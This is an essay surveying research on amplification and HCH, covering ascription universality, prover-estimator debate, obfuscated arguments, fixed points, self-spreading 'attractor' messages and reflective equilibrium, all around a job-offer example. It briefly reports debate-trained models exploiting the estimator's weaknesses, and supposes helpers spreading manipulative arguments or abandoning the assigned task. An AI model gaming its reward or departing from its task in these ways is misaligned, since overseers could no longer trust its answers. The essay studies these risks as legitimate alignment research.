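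We can find out what a question-answering system A believes by asking it, but an arbitrary computation C may not answer questions, so we have to ascribe beliefs to it in some other way. For example, we might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer its beliefs about the position from its moves. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite, we might ascribe to it the belief that 113,327 is prime. Christiano's definition requires the judge to do better than the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C. A method is unreasonable if it does the hard computation itself.

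The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better than another. It would be too much to ask that the better judge be more accurate about every quantity, since even an ignorant rival sometimes guesses luckily. Christiano instead brings in an evaluator, whose own expectations are written E. For a quantity X, E[X] is the evaluator's best estimate of X. If X is 1 when the answer to some question is yes and 0 when it is no, then E[X] is the evaluator's credence in yes. Let E₁ and E₂ be the expectations of two judges. From the evaluator's viewpoint, E₁ *dominates* E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property F of the two judges' beliefs,

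E[X | F(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | F(E₁, E₂)].

The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the evaluator's estimate of X after learning that F holds, and the right side is what the evaluator then expects E₁'s estimate to be. The equation requires the two to match whatever the evaluator learns about the judges. For example, if the evaluator learns that E₁ gives a claim about 70% and E₂ gives it about 40%, the evaluator's own estimate must be about 70%. A property is suitable if it is simple to define and "open", which roughly means that it depends on finitely many of the judges' estimates and still holds after any small enough change in them.

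No fixed judge can dominate every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated than the judge. Christiano therefore assigns each computation C its own judge, A[C], whose resources grow with the complexity of C. Ideally, A[C] needs only slightly more power than C. In a more practical version, A[C] can also use C as a hint, for instance by reading a transcript of C's work. The family of judges is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

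A computation can be an amplification tree, so C could be a smaller tree that splits the question differently. In reply to a commenter, Christiano considered a C that exploits a predictable flaw in the judge's reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking certain kinds of consequences. A universal judge would know about the flaw. The split by topic has such a flaw, because it gives nobody a reason to mention that some losses are permanent. A universal judge who began with topics would know the result of the smaller tree on regrets and why it mattered.

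### Why judges who dominate each other must agree

Christiano does not apply the definition to rival judges, but it has a consequence for them. Suppose that, from a single evaluator's viewpoint, E₁ dominates E₂ and E₂ also dominates E₁. Then two equations hold for every suitable F:

E[X | F] = E[E₁[X] | F]

E[X | F] = E[E₂[X] | F]

The left sides are the same, so the right sides must be equal, and therefore

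E[E₁[X] − E₂[X] | F] = 0.

Let F be the property "E₁[X] exceeds E₂[X] by more than e", where e is some positive number. F is a suitable property as long as X is simple to define, because it depends on only two estimates and a strict inequality still holds after a small enough change in them. But if F holds, the difference between the estimates is more than e, so its expected value given F is also more than e and cannot be zero. The evaluator must therefore give F a probability of zero. The same argument with the judges swapped rules out E₂[X] exceeding E₁[X] by more than e. Since e can be any positive number, the evaluator must be certain that the two judges agree about X.

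The job offer shows why. Let X be 1 if the user, having moved to Singapore, would still want to be there after three years. If the evaluator heard that one judge puts the probability of this at 70% and the other at 40%, one equation would require the evaluator to estimate 70% and the other 40%. An evaluator who trusts both judges this completely cannot have expected to hear those two estimates together.

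Universality compares each judge only with simpler computations, so it does not compare two equally powerful judges with each other. In the comments, Christiano said the aim was to show that a version of HCH with a budget of kn dominates one with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. Two trees that have the same budget but split questions differently could both be universal in this sense without either dominating the other.

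The definition still limits how long they can go on disagreeing as they grow. Suppose that trees split by topic and trees split by regret both form universal families from the same viewpoint. Start with a topic tree that the evaluator already trusts. Some larger regret tree dominates it, a still larger topic tree dominates that one, and so on. Let M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on be the credences of these trees on one yes-or-no question. Whatever the evaluator learns about one credence, the expected value of the next is the same, since the evaluator already trusts the smaller tree and so cannot expect the larger one to move up or down on average. It follows that the expected square of each gap equals the rise in the expected square of the credence:

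E[(Mᵢ₊₁ − Mᵢ)²] = E[Mᵢ₊₁²] − E[Mᵢ²].

When we add up the expected squared gaps between successive credences along the chain, the intermediate terms cancel. Because credences lie between 0 and 1, the total is at most 1/4 however long the chain is. So no more than 25 steps can have a typical gap (the square root of the expected squared gap) of ten percentage points or more, since 25 × 0.1² = 0.25. From the evaluator's viewpoint, topic trees and regret trees must converge on the same answer.

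If the families are universal, this supports the optimist. But it helps little in practice, because the large gaps could come anywhere in the chain. If each tree needs twice the budget of the one before, 25 steps multiply the budget by more than 33 million.

### How much the result covers

Both arguments depend on the evaluator's beliefs. In Christiano's example, a debate judged by "Paul" may be universal from Paul's viewpoint, but a debate judged by Alice cannot be unless Paul believes that Alice knows everything he knows. If Paul trusts one judge and Alice another, the two judges can disagree forever without contradiction, which leaves open whose viewpoint should count. An evaluator can also be wrongly certain that two judges agree.

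The definition is also very strict. If the evaluator has just thought of a random number, a judge must know that number to match the evaluator's estimate of it. Christiano considered the dependence on an evaluator a defect and hoped for a better definition based on justified belief. But he called this a hard problem on which philosophers had not made enough progress.

A judge needs to know what the evaluator knows, but there are good reasons to limit what the people inside an amplification tree can see. Christiano doubted that any of the proposed judges would be universal if the people in them could receive arbitrary inputs, because strange inputs may make people behave badly. But limiting the inputs, as Ought did when it let a judge read only 650 characters, also removes knowledge that people can use only when they see more. Christiano suggested evaluating such a judge from a viewpoint that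 also has less knowledge. A commenter asked why anyone should trust the weaker viewpoint. Christiano replied that, for example, you should be fairly reassured if a version of you who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to do well, even though the system might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen.

The agreement result also covers only quantities with a true value. Whether the user would want to stay in Singapore has one, at least if we can make sense of what would have happened, but "which reply is more helpful" may not. We could define X as the verdict that a large topic tree would give, and the judge who thinks about regrets would then have to predict that verdict. But that judge could predict it perfectly and still consider it bad advice. Christiano warns that the definition becomes tricky when X depends on the judges' own beliefs. So two universal judges might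 agree about the salary, the visits and the user's feelings in three years, and still weigh them differently.

Nobody has shown that HCH is ascription universal. Christiano thought the practical versions would need further mechanisms and worried most about computations that work well for reasons no person can follow. For example, a program might forecast the stock market using a strange piece of matrix algebra. A universal judge would have to infer from the program's record of success what its numbers mean and how far to trust them. Christiano argued that a careful reasoner could probably do this, but called the argument speculative.

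### Would a larger tree find the right questions?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that large trees of people would come close to this. Wentworth compares HCH to a bureaucracy. Most people in real bureaucracies mean well, but the organisations still perform badly, which Wentworth attributes to people being poor at finding good new ways to divide a problem. Production lines and competitive markets show that some problems divide well, but amplification requires dividing almost every problem, including the subproblems.

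Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who asks a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contract law will usually get a better contract than the two can write together, because neither knows which parts of their own knowledge the other is missing. Wentworth sees the same problem in software companies, where a manager can explain a whole task in reasonable detail and the engineers still build the wrong thing. Here the mistake happens before any split, when the manager puts the task into words. If the person at the top of an amplification tree makes this mistake, the helpers have no independent way to find out what was meant.

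Wentworth also took Ought's relay experiments as confirmation. A participant had told Wentworth that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

Defenders of HCH replied that this shows splitting is inefficient, but that HCH was never meant to be efficient. It can devote more than 99% of its effort to checking. The person at the top can forward the question unchanged to many teams, which try different approaches and criticise each other's work, and anyone can ask what an ambiguous instruction meant. All the helpers are copies of one person, or of one carefully chosen team, so they have the same values and no careers to protect. Wei Dai is also sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth was too confident, because economic theories of why organisations waste effort nearly always assume that their members want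 different things. Before the relays, one defender had predicted that one hard puzzle would take more than 50 times as long when split among many people, and remained hopeful about amplification. If copies of one AI model do all the work, developers need to devise good working methods only once, whereas a human organisation has to train every new member.

Wentworth answered that shared aims help less than Wei Dai supposed. Startups of about 20 people who got on well and wanted the same thing still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Extra checking only helps if the person decides to do it and knows what to check. The person could ask a group of helpers to list the questions that matter, but those helpers, and any helpers they ask, face the same difficulty. Watching the process does not help either, because an observer who doesn't know a question is needed won't notice that it's missing.

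This last point is the most serious problem for comparing splits. Comparing two trees exposes an omission only if one of them includes what the other left out. Agreement among 50 trees might mean that their answer is right, or that the same person designed all of them and forgot the visa every time. A large tree could therefore settle on one verdict for a bad reason.

The comparison with bureaucracies is weaker evidence against HCH, which has unlimited labour, than against anything developers could build. The defender who proposed the many teams conceded that a system used in training would not have the resources for such elaborate arrangements. A cautious tree that fails to find a good split might also return "I don't know", which would be disappointing but would not produce two opposing verdicts. Wentworth thought that copies of a suitable researcher might do fairly well if they worked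 in small teams with a shared forum and rewards for solving problems. This is close to what the defender proposed, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the people involved would think of the right questions.

### Stable and unstable splits

Work on debate explains more exactly how a bad split can hide an error. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which may be too hard for any computer to find. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into 100 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Everyone knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but nobody can say which. Theorists call this an *obfuscated argument*. If the debater had instead split the question into the steps of the quick test, an opponent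 could have found the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which an opponent can win without finding the false subclaim. One AI model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, labels its probability too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the bottom, a human judges a question small enough to answer directly. The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying the estimator's errors. In a simple version of the prime number example, where exactly one range contains a factor, the estimator can give each range a 1% chance of being the false one. The prover cannot locate the factor either, so it cannot find an estimate that is badly wrong.

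But this method lets an honest prover lose if the estimator slightly lowers many probabilities and the changes add up to a different verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* split when the prover is honest. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities lead to an error of at most ρ × ε in the main claim's probability. The 2025 version of the paper measured the errors in conditional probabilities, which caused a mistake in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

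ρ depends heavily on the combining rule. Suppose a main claim has 21 subclaims, all true, and the estimator is off by four percentage points on each. If the main claim needs every subclaim to be true, the errors can add up to 21 × 4 = 84 points, so ρ is 21. If it needs only a majority, at least 11 subclaims must fail together to change the result. The error is then at most 21/11 × 4, or less than eight points, and ρ is about 1.9. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ for a tree of depth d. At a depth of three, ignoring constant factors, that is 9,261 debates if every subclaim must be true and about 7 if a majority is enough.

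Ought's weakest-link rule is strict, since one failed step is enough to reject the root claim. Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She said that stability, as then defined, excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Under the revised definition, such arguments have a ρ, but it is so large that they gain nothing over ordinary debate. Barnes did not think the result should much change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that rely on splitting.

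Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable splits exist when the smallest claims have enough independent evidence behind them. They compare stability to a common check in medical and scientific reviews, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the overall conclusion changes. The verdict on the job offer would do badly on such a check, because the judge counts two gains against one loss, and turning either gain into a loss reverses the verdict. Money, career and family are also not independent pieces of evidence for a single fact, so adding more such topics would not necessarily make the verdict more stable.

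The prover needs only one stable split to defend a true claim. It loses on average if it uses an unstable one, so training should teach it to find a stable one. If it can't find any, the process rejects the claim even though it is true, so the verdict on a true claim can depend on the split. The protection against false claims does not depend on stability, because a dishonest prover gains nothing on average from an unstable split.

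Training may not produce the behavior that the rewards encourage. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading questions, starting both from a one-billion-parameter language model. The models settled into useless strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses instead of becoming more truthful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the rewards and the way such models learn. Their models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

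Stability concerns small errors within a split, not differences between splits. In their theory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a split as a way to work out an answer that human judgments on the smallest questions have already fixed. Every valid split therefore leads to the same answer when the subanswers are correct, and two honest provers with different stable splits would defend the same answer. But splitting the job offer by topic gives a different answer from splitting it by regret, even when every helper is right. At least one of these splits must be invalid in this sense, but the judge cannot use the theory to tell which.

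## The view that amplification leaves several answers open

In a comment on Christiano's post on HCH, cousin_it doubted the optimist's assumption that there is one answer for larger and larger trees to converge on. HCH is defined as a *fixed point*, meaning a way of answering that stays the same when the person consults a machine that answers in that way. Such a definition can have many solutions, and some may be strange. For example, the machine might respond to every question with a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. The person would then answer exactly as the machine does, which satisfies the definition.

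Christiano agreed that this can happen unless the questions are "well-founded", which roughly means that every chain of subquestions ends. Christiano added that if one of the solutions is bad, someone has to rule it out and should not count on the method to find the right one on its own.

### Three ways of using the machine

Suppose messages have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many questions and answers. We can then describe the machine by a table T that lists its answer to every question. If Hugh answers every question while consulting T, his answers form a new table, F(T). A fixed point is a table for which F(T) = T.

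Take a single question, whether the user in Manchester should accept the job in Singapore, and allow only the answers "accept" and "decline". If Hugh repeats whatever the machine says, then

F(accept) = accept and F(decline) = decline,

so both answers are fixed points. With a million possible answers there would be a million fixed points, most of them nonsense. Few people would copy a machine so blindly, but someone who defers to it on every difficult question comes close. Christiano's post also defines a version of HCH in which a market predicts what a person will say after consulting that same market. If the person trusts the market, a prediction of "accept" will come true, and so would a prediction of "decline".

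If Hugh always contradicts the machine, then

F(accept) = decline and F(decline) = accept,

and there is no fixed point. Developers who trained one model after another on Hugh's answers would get opposite advice from odd and even rounds. There are finitely many tables and each one determines the next, so any such series must end up either at a fixed point or in a cycle like this one.

Allowing random answers guarantees a fixed point here, but not a useful one. If the machine says "accept" with probability p, a contrary Hugh says "accept" with probability 1 − p, and the two match when p is 1/2. The same idea works more generally. *Bounded oracle induction* notes that reflective oracles, idealised machines that can answer questions about programs that consult the same machine, rely on the Kakutani fixed-point theorem. The theorem gives conditions under which at least one fixed point exists,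 but there may be others. A Hugh who repeats the machine now has a fixed point for every p from 0 to 1, and a contrary Hugh's only fixed point amounts to deciding about the user's career by coin toss.

Richard Kennaway, another commenter, suggested avoiding both problems by having Hugh ask the machine only questions "smaller" than the one he is answering. Each question has a size, which is a whole number. Hugh answers questions of size 0 without help, so each has only one possible answer, provided that he always responds to the same question in the same way. If every question smaller than n has only one possible answer, then so does every question of size n. Hugh's first subquestion depends only on the question he receives, so there is only one he could ask. It is smaller than n, so only one answer can come back. That answer determines his next subquestion, and so on until he gives his final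 answer. By induction, exactly one table satisfies F(T) = T.

For multiplication, the size could be the number of digits. A question like whether to accept the job offer has no natural size, since it is hard to say whether "Would the user regret leaving their mother?" is smaller than "Should the user accept?" Vaniver suggested attaching a number to each question to record how far people have already subdivided it. Hugh could also pass on the whole chain of questions above the current one, so that a helper would notice if A depended on B, B on C, and C on A.

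Limiting the tree's depth also produces a single answer. cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine a tree with ten levels in which each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions of the level below, for a total of 1,111,111,111 days of thought. Christiano guessed that a tree of about this size could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with some extra help in passing information around, but said most people were less optimistic. Even if everyone in such a tree is contrary, it gives only one answer, because the people on the bottom level have no machine to contradict. But that answer depends on the number of levels. If a contrary Hugh on his own would say "accept", a tree with ten levels gives "decline" and a tree with eleven gives "accept".

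### One answer for each way of splitting

The induction takes Hugh's way of choosing subquestions as given. Two judges of the job offer might both ask only smaller questions, with one always splitting by topic and the other always by regret. Each judge's HCH has exactly one fixed point, but the proof doesn't require the two fixed points to be the same, so the first judge's HCH can give the answer "accept" and the second's "decline".

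The time limit can matter in the same way, since a judge with time for one more subquestion might reverse the verdict. Each limit gives exactly one answer, but the definition of HCH doesn't specify the limit.

The person can change as well. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, described HCH as an amplified version of a fixed person at a fixed moment, with no chance to learn better ways of answering questions. If Hugh reads a memoir about emigration on Wednesday evening, he may split the question differently on Thursday than he would have on Wednesday morning, and each version of him has its own HCH. Kennaway complained that a Hugh who asks only smaller questions will get the same answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. If Kennaway is right, HCH's answer will also depend on where Hugh starts whenever his unaided answer would.

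This matters because *Epistemology of HCH* treats HCH as a philosophical abstraction, meant to make vague intuitions about enlightened judgment precise enough to help align an AI system. One intuition is that an enlightened judgment takes many perspectives into account, and another is that it shouldn't change without additional information. The two judges of the job offer together fail the second condition, since only their choice of questions differs and nobody has learned anything new about the user's life. We also can't tell by observation which of them is wrong because, as *Epistemology of HCH* points out, nobody has access to real-world examples of enlightened judgment to compare with HCH's answers.

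### Messages that reproduce themselves

Charlie Steiner, who also works on AI alignment, argued that large trees have a further problem even if their answers are unique. Steiner imagined a perfectly simulated person who has two weeks to answer a question and can consult fresh copies, who each get two weeks too. The computer running the simulation is large but finite, so the tree eventually ends, and Steiner thought this mostly removed the problem of multiple fixed points. The further problem is that the people in the tree keep reading and writing messages, and some kinds of message tend to produce more of the same kind.

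Steiner called a set of messages an *attractor* if it is small compared with the set of all possible messages and a person who receives one message from it will send another from it. For example, someone who receives a very sad text might write a very sad question to the next copy, who then does the same. The tree can still finish, because sad copies can eventually decide that they have no more questions. An attractor can also be good, as when careful answers encourage more careful answers.

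As answers pass back up, each one also depends on the question that person received, so no small set of answers is likely to reproduce itself every time. Steiner therefore considered sets that probably reproduce themselves. If each person passes on a trait with 95% probability, it survives ten levels about 60% of the time but a hundred levels less than 1% of the time. If the risk of losing it shrinks fast enough from one level to the next, for example from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, it has a 50% chance of lasting forever.

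An attractor has to recover from small changes, since people rarely copy a message exactly. Steiner therefore thought that cousin_it's brainwashing message would be a poor attractor if it relied on, say, a precise pattern of flashing lights. Large attractors should look more like exaggerated ordinary human behaviour. Steiner's guesses included emotional styles, very funny jokes, seductive conspiracy theories and convincing arguments for doing something other than the assigned task. *Epistemology of HCH* gives a possible example of the last kind, based on an argument by Joe Collman about debate. A helper who wants to do as much good as possible might ignore the question about Singapore and send back a cure for a type of cancer.

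Steiner also guessed that the answer could depend on how a problem is framed. A person who starts thinking about something in one way may continue that way, even though a different prompt would have led them just as easily to another approach. In the job offer example, a judge who asks what the user would regret may lead a helper to ask what emigrants regret most, and that helper may lead another to look for the worst cases. Each question makes sense given the one before, but the extra £9,000 a year may never come up. If the first question had been about the user's finances, most of the questions in a tree of the same size might have been about rent and tax.

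Steiner did not expect all good reasoning to belong to one attractor, so two trees that both start well could still reach different answers. Asking many copies of oneself for arguments that could change one's mind may not be a reliable safeguard. The arguments most likely to come back are those that spread well among the copies, and they may spread because of a psychological weakness that all the copies share. Steiner concluded that on subjective and philosophical questions, HCH is "highly subject to philosophical luck".

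Steiner presented the list of attractors as speculation and had no data on how easily people pass a mood or a framing along a chain. The argument also depends on the number and size of the attractors. If there are countless tiny ones, they don't help much in predicting what a tree will do. A shallow tree may also finish before any attractor has much effect.

One commenter replied that human reflection in general carries the same risk. If researchers could plausibly solve a problem themselves, a reliable enough imitation of them with more time should solve it too. The researchers would also end up in a strange attractor if the imitation would.

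Steiner accepted that a person's ordinary life can be seen as a process with attractors, but thought HCH was more vulnerable to them. HCH contains copies of a single mind, so nobody with a different temperament can interrupt. A person can also pass far more to their future self by remembering than they could by writing to a copy. And each copy has to produce an answer, whereas nobody expects people to hand one to their future selves at the end of every day.

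The commenter offered a remedy for each difference. HCH could simulate a community of researchers who post on a forum, and each round could last long enough for them to absorb the previous round's results. The question could also be open-ended, such as asking for the most useful thoughts the group could have in a million rounds. In each round, the researchers would then study the previous round's thoughts and try to improve on them. Steiner agreed that these problems have fairly obvious solutions if the copies are faithful imitations of people, but expected them to be harder to solve in a trained approximation of HCH. A mixed community would probably make it harder for one person's framing to dominate, but someone would still have to choose which community to simulate, and different communities might reach different conclusions.

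### Whether reflection has one endpoint

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s. John Rawls proposed that people can justify their moral views by a method he called *reflective equilibrium*. You start with judgments about particular cases, look for principles that explain them, and revise one or the other when they conflict, until they all fit together. In the version Rawls favoured, you also consider every plausible rival principle and the arguments for it. Nobody could finish this, so the method, like HCH, describes what a person would conclude after far more thought than they have time for.

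According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, critics object that the method need not lead to a unique result. Two people who start with different judgments can reach different equilibria, and one person can have several available, because the same principles and judgments may fit together in more than one way. Rawls acknowledged that a person's starting judgments, and even the course of their reflection, may affect the principles they settle on, but he set the question aside. Some critics add that the order and wording of cases can influence people's judgments, even when they consider those factors irrelevant. Defenders reply that people who know about such effects can correct for them as part of the method.

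Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, counted the possible endpoints by simulating a formal model in which an agent holds a set of commitments and looks for a theory that explains them. For example, an agent might believe that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but must not push someone in front of it to save the five. The agent then considers the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This fits the second belief but contradicts the first, so the agent has to give up either the first belief or the principle.

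The model scores each combination of commitments C and theory T, given the initial commitments C₀, by the formula

Z = 0.55 × A(C, T) + 0.35 × S(T) + 0.10 × F(C | C₀).

A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S measures how much it explains with few principles, and F measures how close the commitments remain to the agent's initial ones. The agent adjusts the theory and the commitments in turn to raise the score. Freivogel counted the result as a full equilibrium only if no other combination scored higher and the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else. In the trolley example, the agent keeps the principle and gives up the belief that the bystander may divert the trolley.

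Freivogel generated 13,000 sets of random arguments about seven sentences and tried two starting points for each. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these (77%) led to only one. The other 23% led to several because the agent sometimes reached a step where two adjustments scored equally well, and the program chose between them at random. An agent could therefore start with the same beliefs, follow the same rules and reach a different equilibrium.

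Different starting points made agreement much less likely. In 2,444 cases, each of the two starting points for a set of arguments led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two agents reached the same one in 648 of them, or 27%. Freivogel expected agreement to be even less likely on realistic questions, because they involve far more than seven sentences and there is no agreed formula for weighing simplicity against fit.

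The simulated agents never talked to each other, though, whereas people in an HCH tree can compare their conclusions and look for the step where they diverged. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a whole community. They ensured that each agent would reach an equilibrium and placed many constraints on how the agents deliberated, but the community still rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. Both studies are good evidence that making beliefs coherent is not enough to single out one answer. They are weaker evidence that real people would remain divided after a long discussion, because neither study simulated HCH or used human participants.

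### Which idealised self to trust

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises a related difficulty for the view that what you should value depends on what an ideal version of you would value. The view is popular, partly because it allows people to be wrong about their own values without assuming moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. HCH is similar in that the standard for Hugh's answers is what a much better informed Hugh would conclude.

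There are many ways to make someone better informed. Suppose you consider yourself an altruist but know that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn you into an egoist. If your ideal self has read everything, including this novel, it would think the book had shown you a better way to live, while your present self might call it brainwashing. Carlsmith doubts that facts alone can settle which description is right. You may also come to value quite different things depending on which book you read first or which person you meet first, even if you eventually have all the same experiences.

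If you choose the process of idealisation yourself, you may be torn between several, and your choice might depend on something as trivial as the weather. You might also choose badly, for example by picking a process that locks in your current beliefs before you have learned much.

Another option is to let your ideal self approve the process that produced it. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass. If a process turned you into someone who cared only about making paperclips, that person would probably approve of it, since it led them to care about what they now consider important. The same problem arises when Hugh repeats whatever the machine says. Every answer is then a fixed point, so being a fixed point is no evidence that an answer is good.

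Carlsmith also considers setting a limit, such as ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years and checking each other's reasoning. Any such limit seems arbitrary, because a hundred copies, or copies with a billion years to think, might have found a mistake. HCH also has to stop somewhere if its answer is to be unique.

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has automatic authority over you. You can treat ideal versions of yourself as advisers, but you have to choose which to listen to, and that choice partly creates your values instead of revealing them. One reader replied that idealisation is still a useful rule of thumb, even if it fails as a definition of what is good. The reader suggested proceeding in small steps, first removing obvious problems such as exhaustion or immediate danger, then letting each improved version of you choose the next step. The reader admitted that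 even these steps involve value judgments, since a person has conflicting desires and different processes may favour different ones. Developers would build amplification in a similar way, one round of training at a time. The reader's argument therefore gives people a reason to trust the next round more than their unaided judgment, but it doesn't show that another series of sensible steps would end in the same place.

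### Several acceptable answers, or contradictory ones

Several endpoints can all rule out some of the same answers. Carlsmith points out that a person's plausible ideal selves may disagree about a great deal and still all reject a life spent eating bricks or torturing cats. Similarly, trees that split the Singapore question differently might lead to different answers about whether to accept, but all lead to advice against resigning before the contract arrives.

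Freivogel found a similar pattern. In a second set of simulations, agents started from every consistent set of commitments about the seven sentences, 2,186 in all. For a typical set of arguments, 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. So reflection ruled out most positions, but it didn't settle individual questions, because for every sentence, at least one equilibrium included it and another included its negation. Covering both sides of every question almost always took agents with different starting points. A single starting point did so in only eight of 30,879 cases.

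Freivogel also uses a distinction drawn by the philosopher Folke Tersman. Two sets of beliefs merely *differ* if one contains something the other lacks, but they are *incompatible* if one contains a claim that the other implies is false. In the simulations with two starting points, only 7% of the pairs of initial commitments were compatible, compared with 31% of the resulting pairs of equilibria. Reflection therefore brought agents closer together, but most pairs of equilibria still contradicted each other.

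Many differences between trees should be harmless by this standard. If one tree produces advice to negotiate a higher salary and another produces advice to ask for two paid flights home each year, the user can do both. Other differences mean that someone has made a mistake. If one tree's answer is that the user may stay in Singapore after losing the job and another's is that they may not, at least one answer is wrong about the visa rules, and more research should show which.

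The conflict between "accept" and "decline" could remain after the helpers have corrected every factual error. T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher who defends reflective equilibrium, suggests asking where two lines of reflection diverged and whether either person, looking back, would change a judgment. If neither would, Scanlon thinks we may conclude that the two views are equally justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this conclusion can be as objective as the conclusion that one view is better justified than the other.

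For the job offer, that would mean that accepting and declining are both reasonable. But the judge has to say which of the two replies is more helpful, and they cannot both be. If developers train a model on the verdicts of only one tree, the model will learn to favour one piece of advice in cases where a different tree, built with equal care, would have favoured the other.

Letting the judge declare a tie would help. So would adding a third reply that told the user what they would gain in money and career, what they would lose in time with their mother, and which priorities would favour each choice. Judges who split the question by topic and judges who split it by regret might both prefer this reply to the two one-sided ones. But if the user has asked the model to answer the firm for them, it must either accept or refuse, and the judges would still disagree about which it should do.

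## The view that the split is a choice designers must make

The two judges of the job offer would have agreed on how to proceed if someone had told them beforehand how to split the question. Similarly, in an election with three candidates, the same ballots can elect one person if the candidate with the most first choices wins, and another if the last-placed candidate is eliminated and those ballots pass to the voters' second choices. Nobody concludes that the voters contradicted themselves. A country picks a counting rule before the vote, and that rule determines the winner. On a third view of amplification, the split is likewise part of the rules. "Amplification favours accepting the job" is then incomplete, like "Smith won the most support", until someone specifies how the judges had to divide the question.

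A reader of William Saunders's post *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* separated two problems that help to explain this view. The first is defining a target, meaning a standard of good behaviour that a model could in principle learn, and the second is training the model to meet it reliably. Arithmetic supplies the target for 351 × 5,019, so the split belongs to the second problem, and a poor split only makes the target harder to meet. The job offer has no target until someone has said how judges should divide the question and combine the reports.

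### A hired worker, a table and a manual

Saunders, who designed two of the questioning strategies for Ought's game, thought people often picture HCH without this choice. They imagine a worker, Bob, who does small jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Bob reads one question, thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and writes an answer, without seeing the rest of the tree. People trust this arrangement because Bob means well and reasons as humans do, and because he writes in ordinary language that others can monitor.

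Saunders contrasted Bob with a lookup table written by a team of AI safety researchers led by Alice. The team writes down 100 million queries that they believe capture all human reasoning, along with the subquestions to ask for each query and some simple code that combines the answers. The "human" in HCH then only looks up entries in the table. At ten minutes per entry, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to write it.

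An overseer's manual is a more practical version of the same idea. Alice's team writes instructions for splitting questions, and Bob studies and follows them while the team checks his work. The team has run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows what sort of subquestions he will ask. Saunders compared him to a translator, who can put any ten-word English sentence into German on request, even though nobody could write out the translations of all such sentences.

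If Bob is an ordinary hired worker, he splits the job offer by topic or by regret, depending on what occurs to him. With a table or a manual, Alice's team has already chosen the split, and anyone who dislikes the verdict can look up the instruction that led to it. Saunders thought that a tree of hired workers might eventually hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident, and that careful design could prevent this. How much design it would take was an open question.

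Wei Dai objected that the table and the manual give up one of amplification's main attractions. Dai quoted Daniel Dewey, who had liked the approach because an AI system would learn to reason in ways that people endorse, so researchers would not have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building the system. If Bob merely carries out the manual, Alice's team has to solve those problems in advance.

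Saunders agreed to some extent. Bob can still use some judgment, for example by answering a question correctly despite a typo that the table couldn't handle. But the team could automatically add misspelled versions of every query and a thousand different questions that check for signs of trouble. A formal theory of reasoning would be far shorter than the table, so the table leaves more room for corrections of this kind. The team would still need a way to correct every kind of mistake. Saunders expected this to be easier than completing a formal theory, but still tricky.

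Another reader thought the table and manual sounded like old-fashioned AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand, and that HCH had therefore not made it much easier to define a good standard. Saunders replied that HCH might make such rules easier to specify, but had no rigorous argument for this.

Dai's objection shows that the third view takes a lot of resources to put into practice, but designers still can't avoid the choice, because hiring Bob without a manual is a choice too. If most of the available workers tend to think in lists of pros and cons, they will split the questions in the tree that way, even though nobody decided that they should.

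### How much Bob can read

The length of the manual depends on how much Bob is allowed to see. Saunders's post distinguishes a *high-bandwidth* overseer, who has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much as time allows, from a *low-bandwidth* overseer, who can read only messages from a limited set and must pass on everything else unread. Limiting the messages is a safety measure, because a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail might turn one helper against the system, and that helper could pass it on to others.

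Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word phrases, while 10³⁰ messages are enough for phrases of about seven words. A helper limited to two words at a time could not read "mother lives alone" and so could not draw on people's unstated knowledge about families, which the manual would have to supply. Saunders concluded that an AI system trained this way would not really learn to reason from humans. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the system would learn from that.

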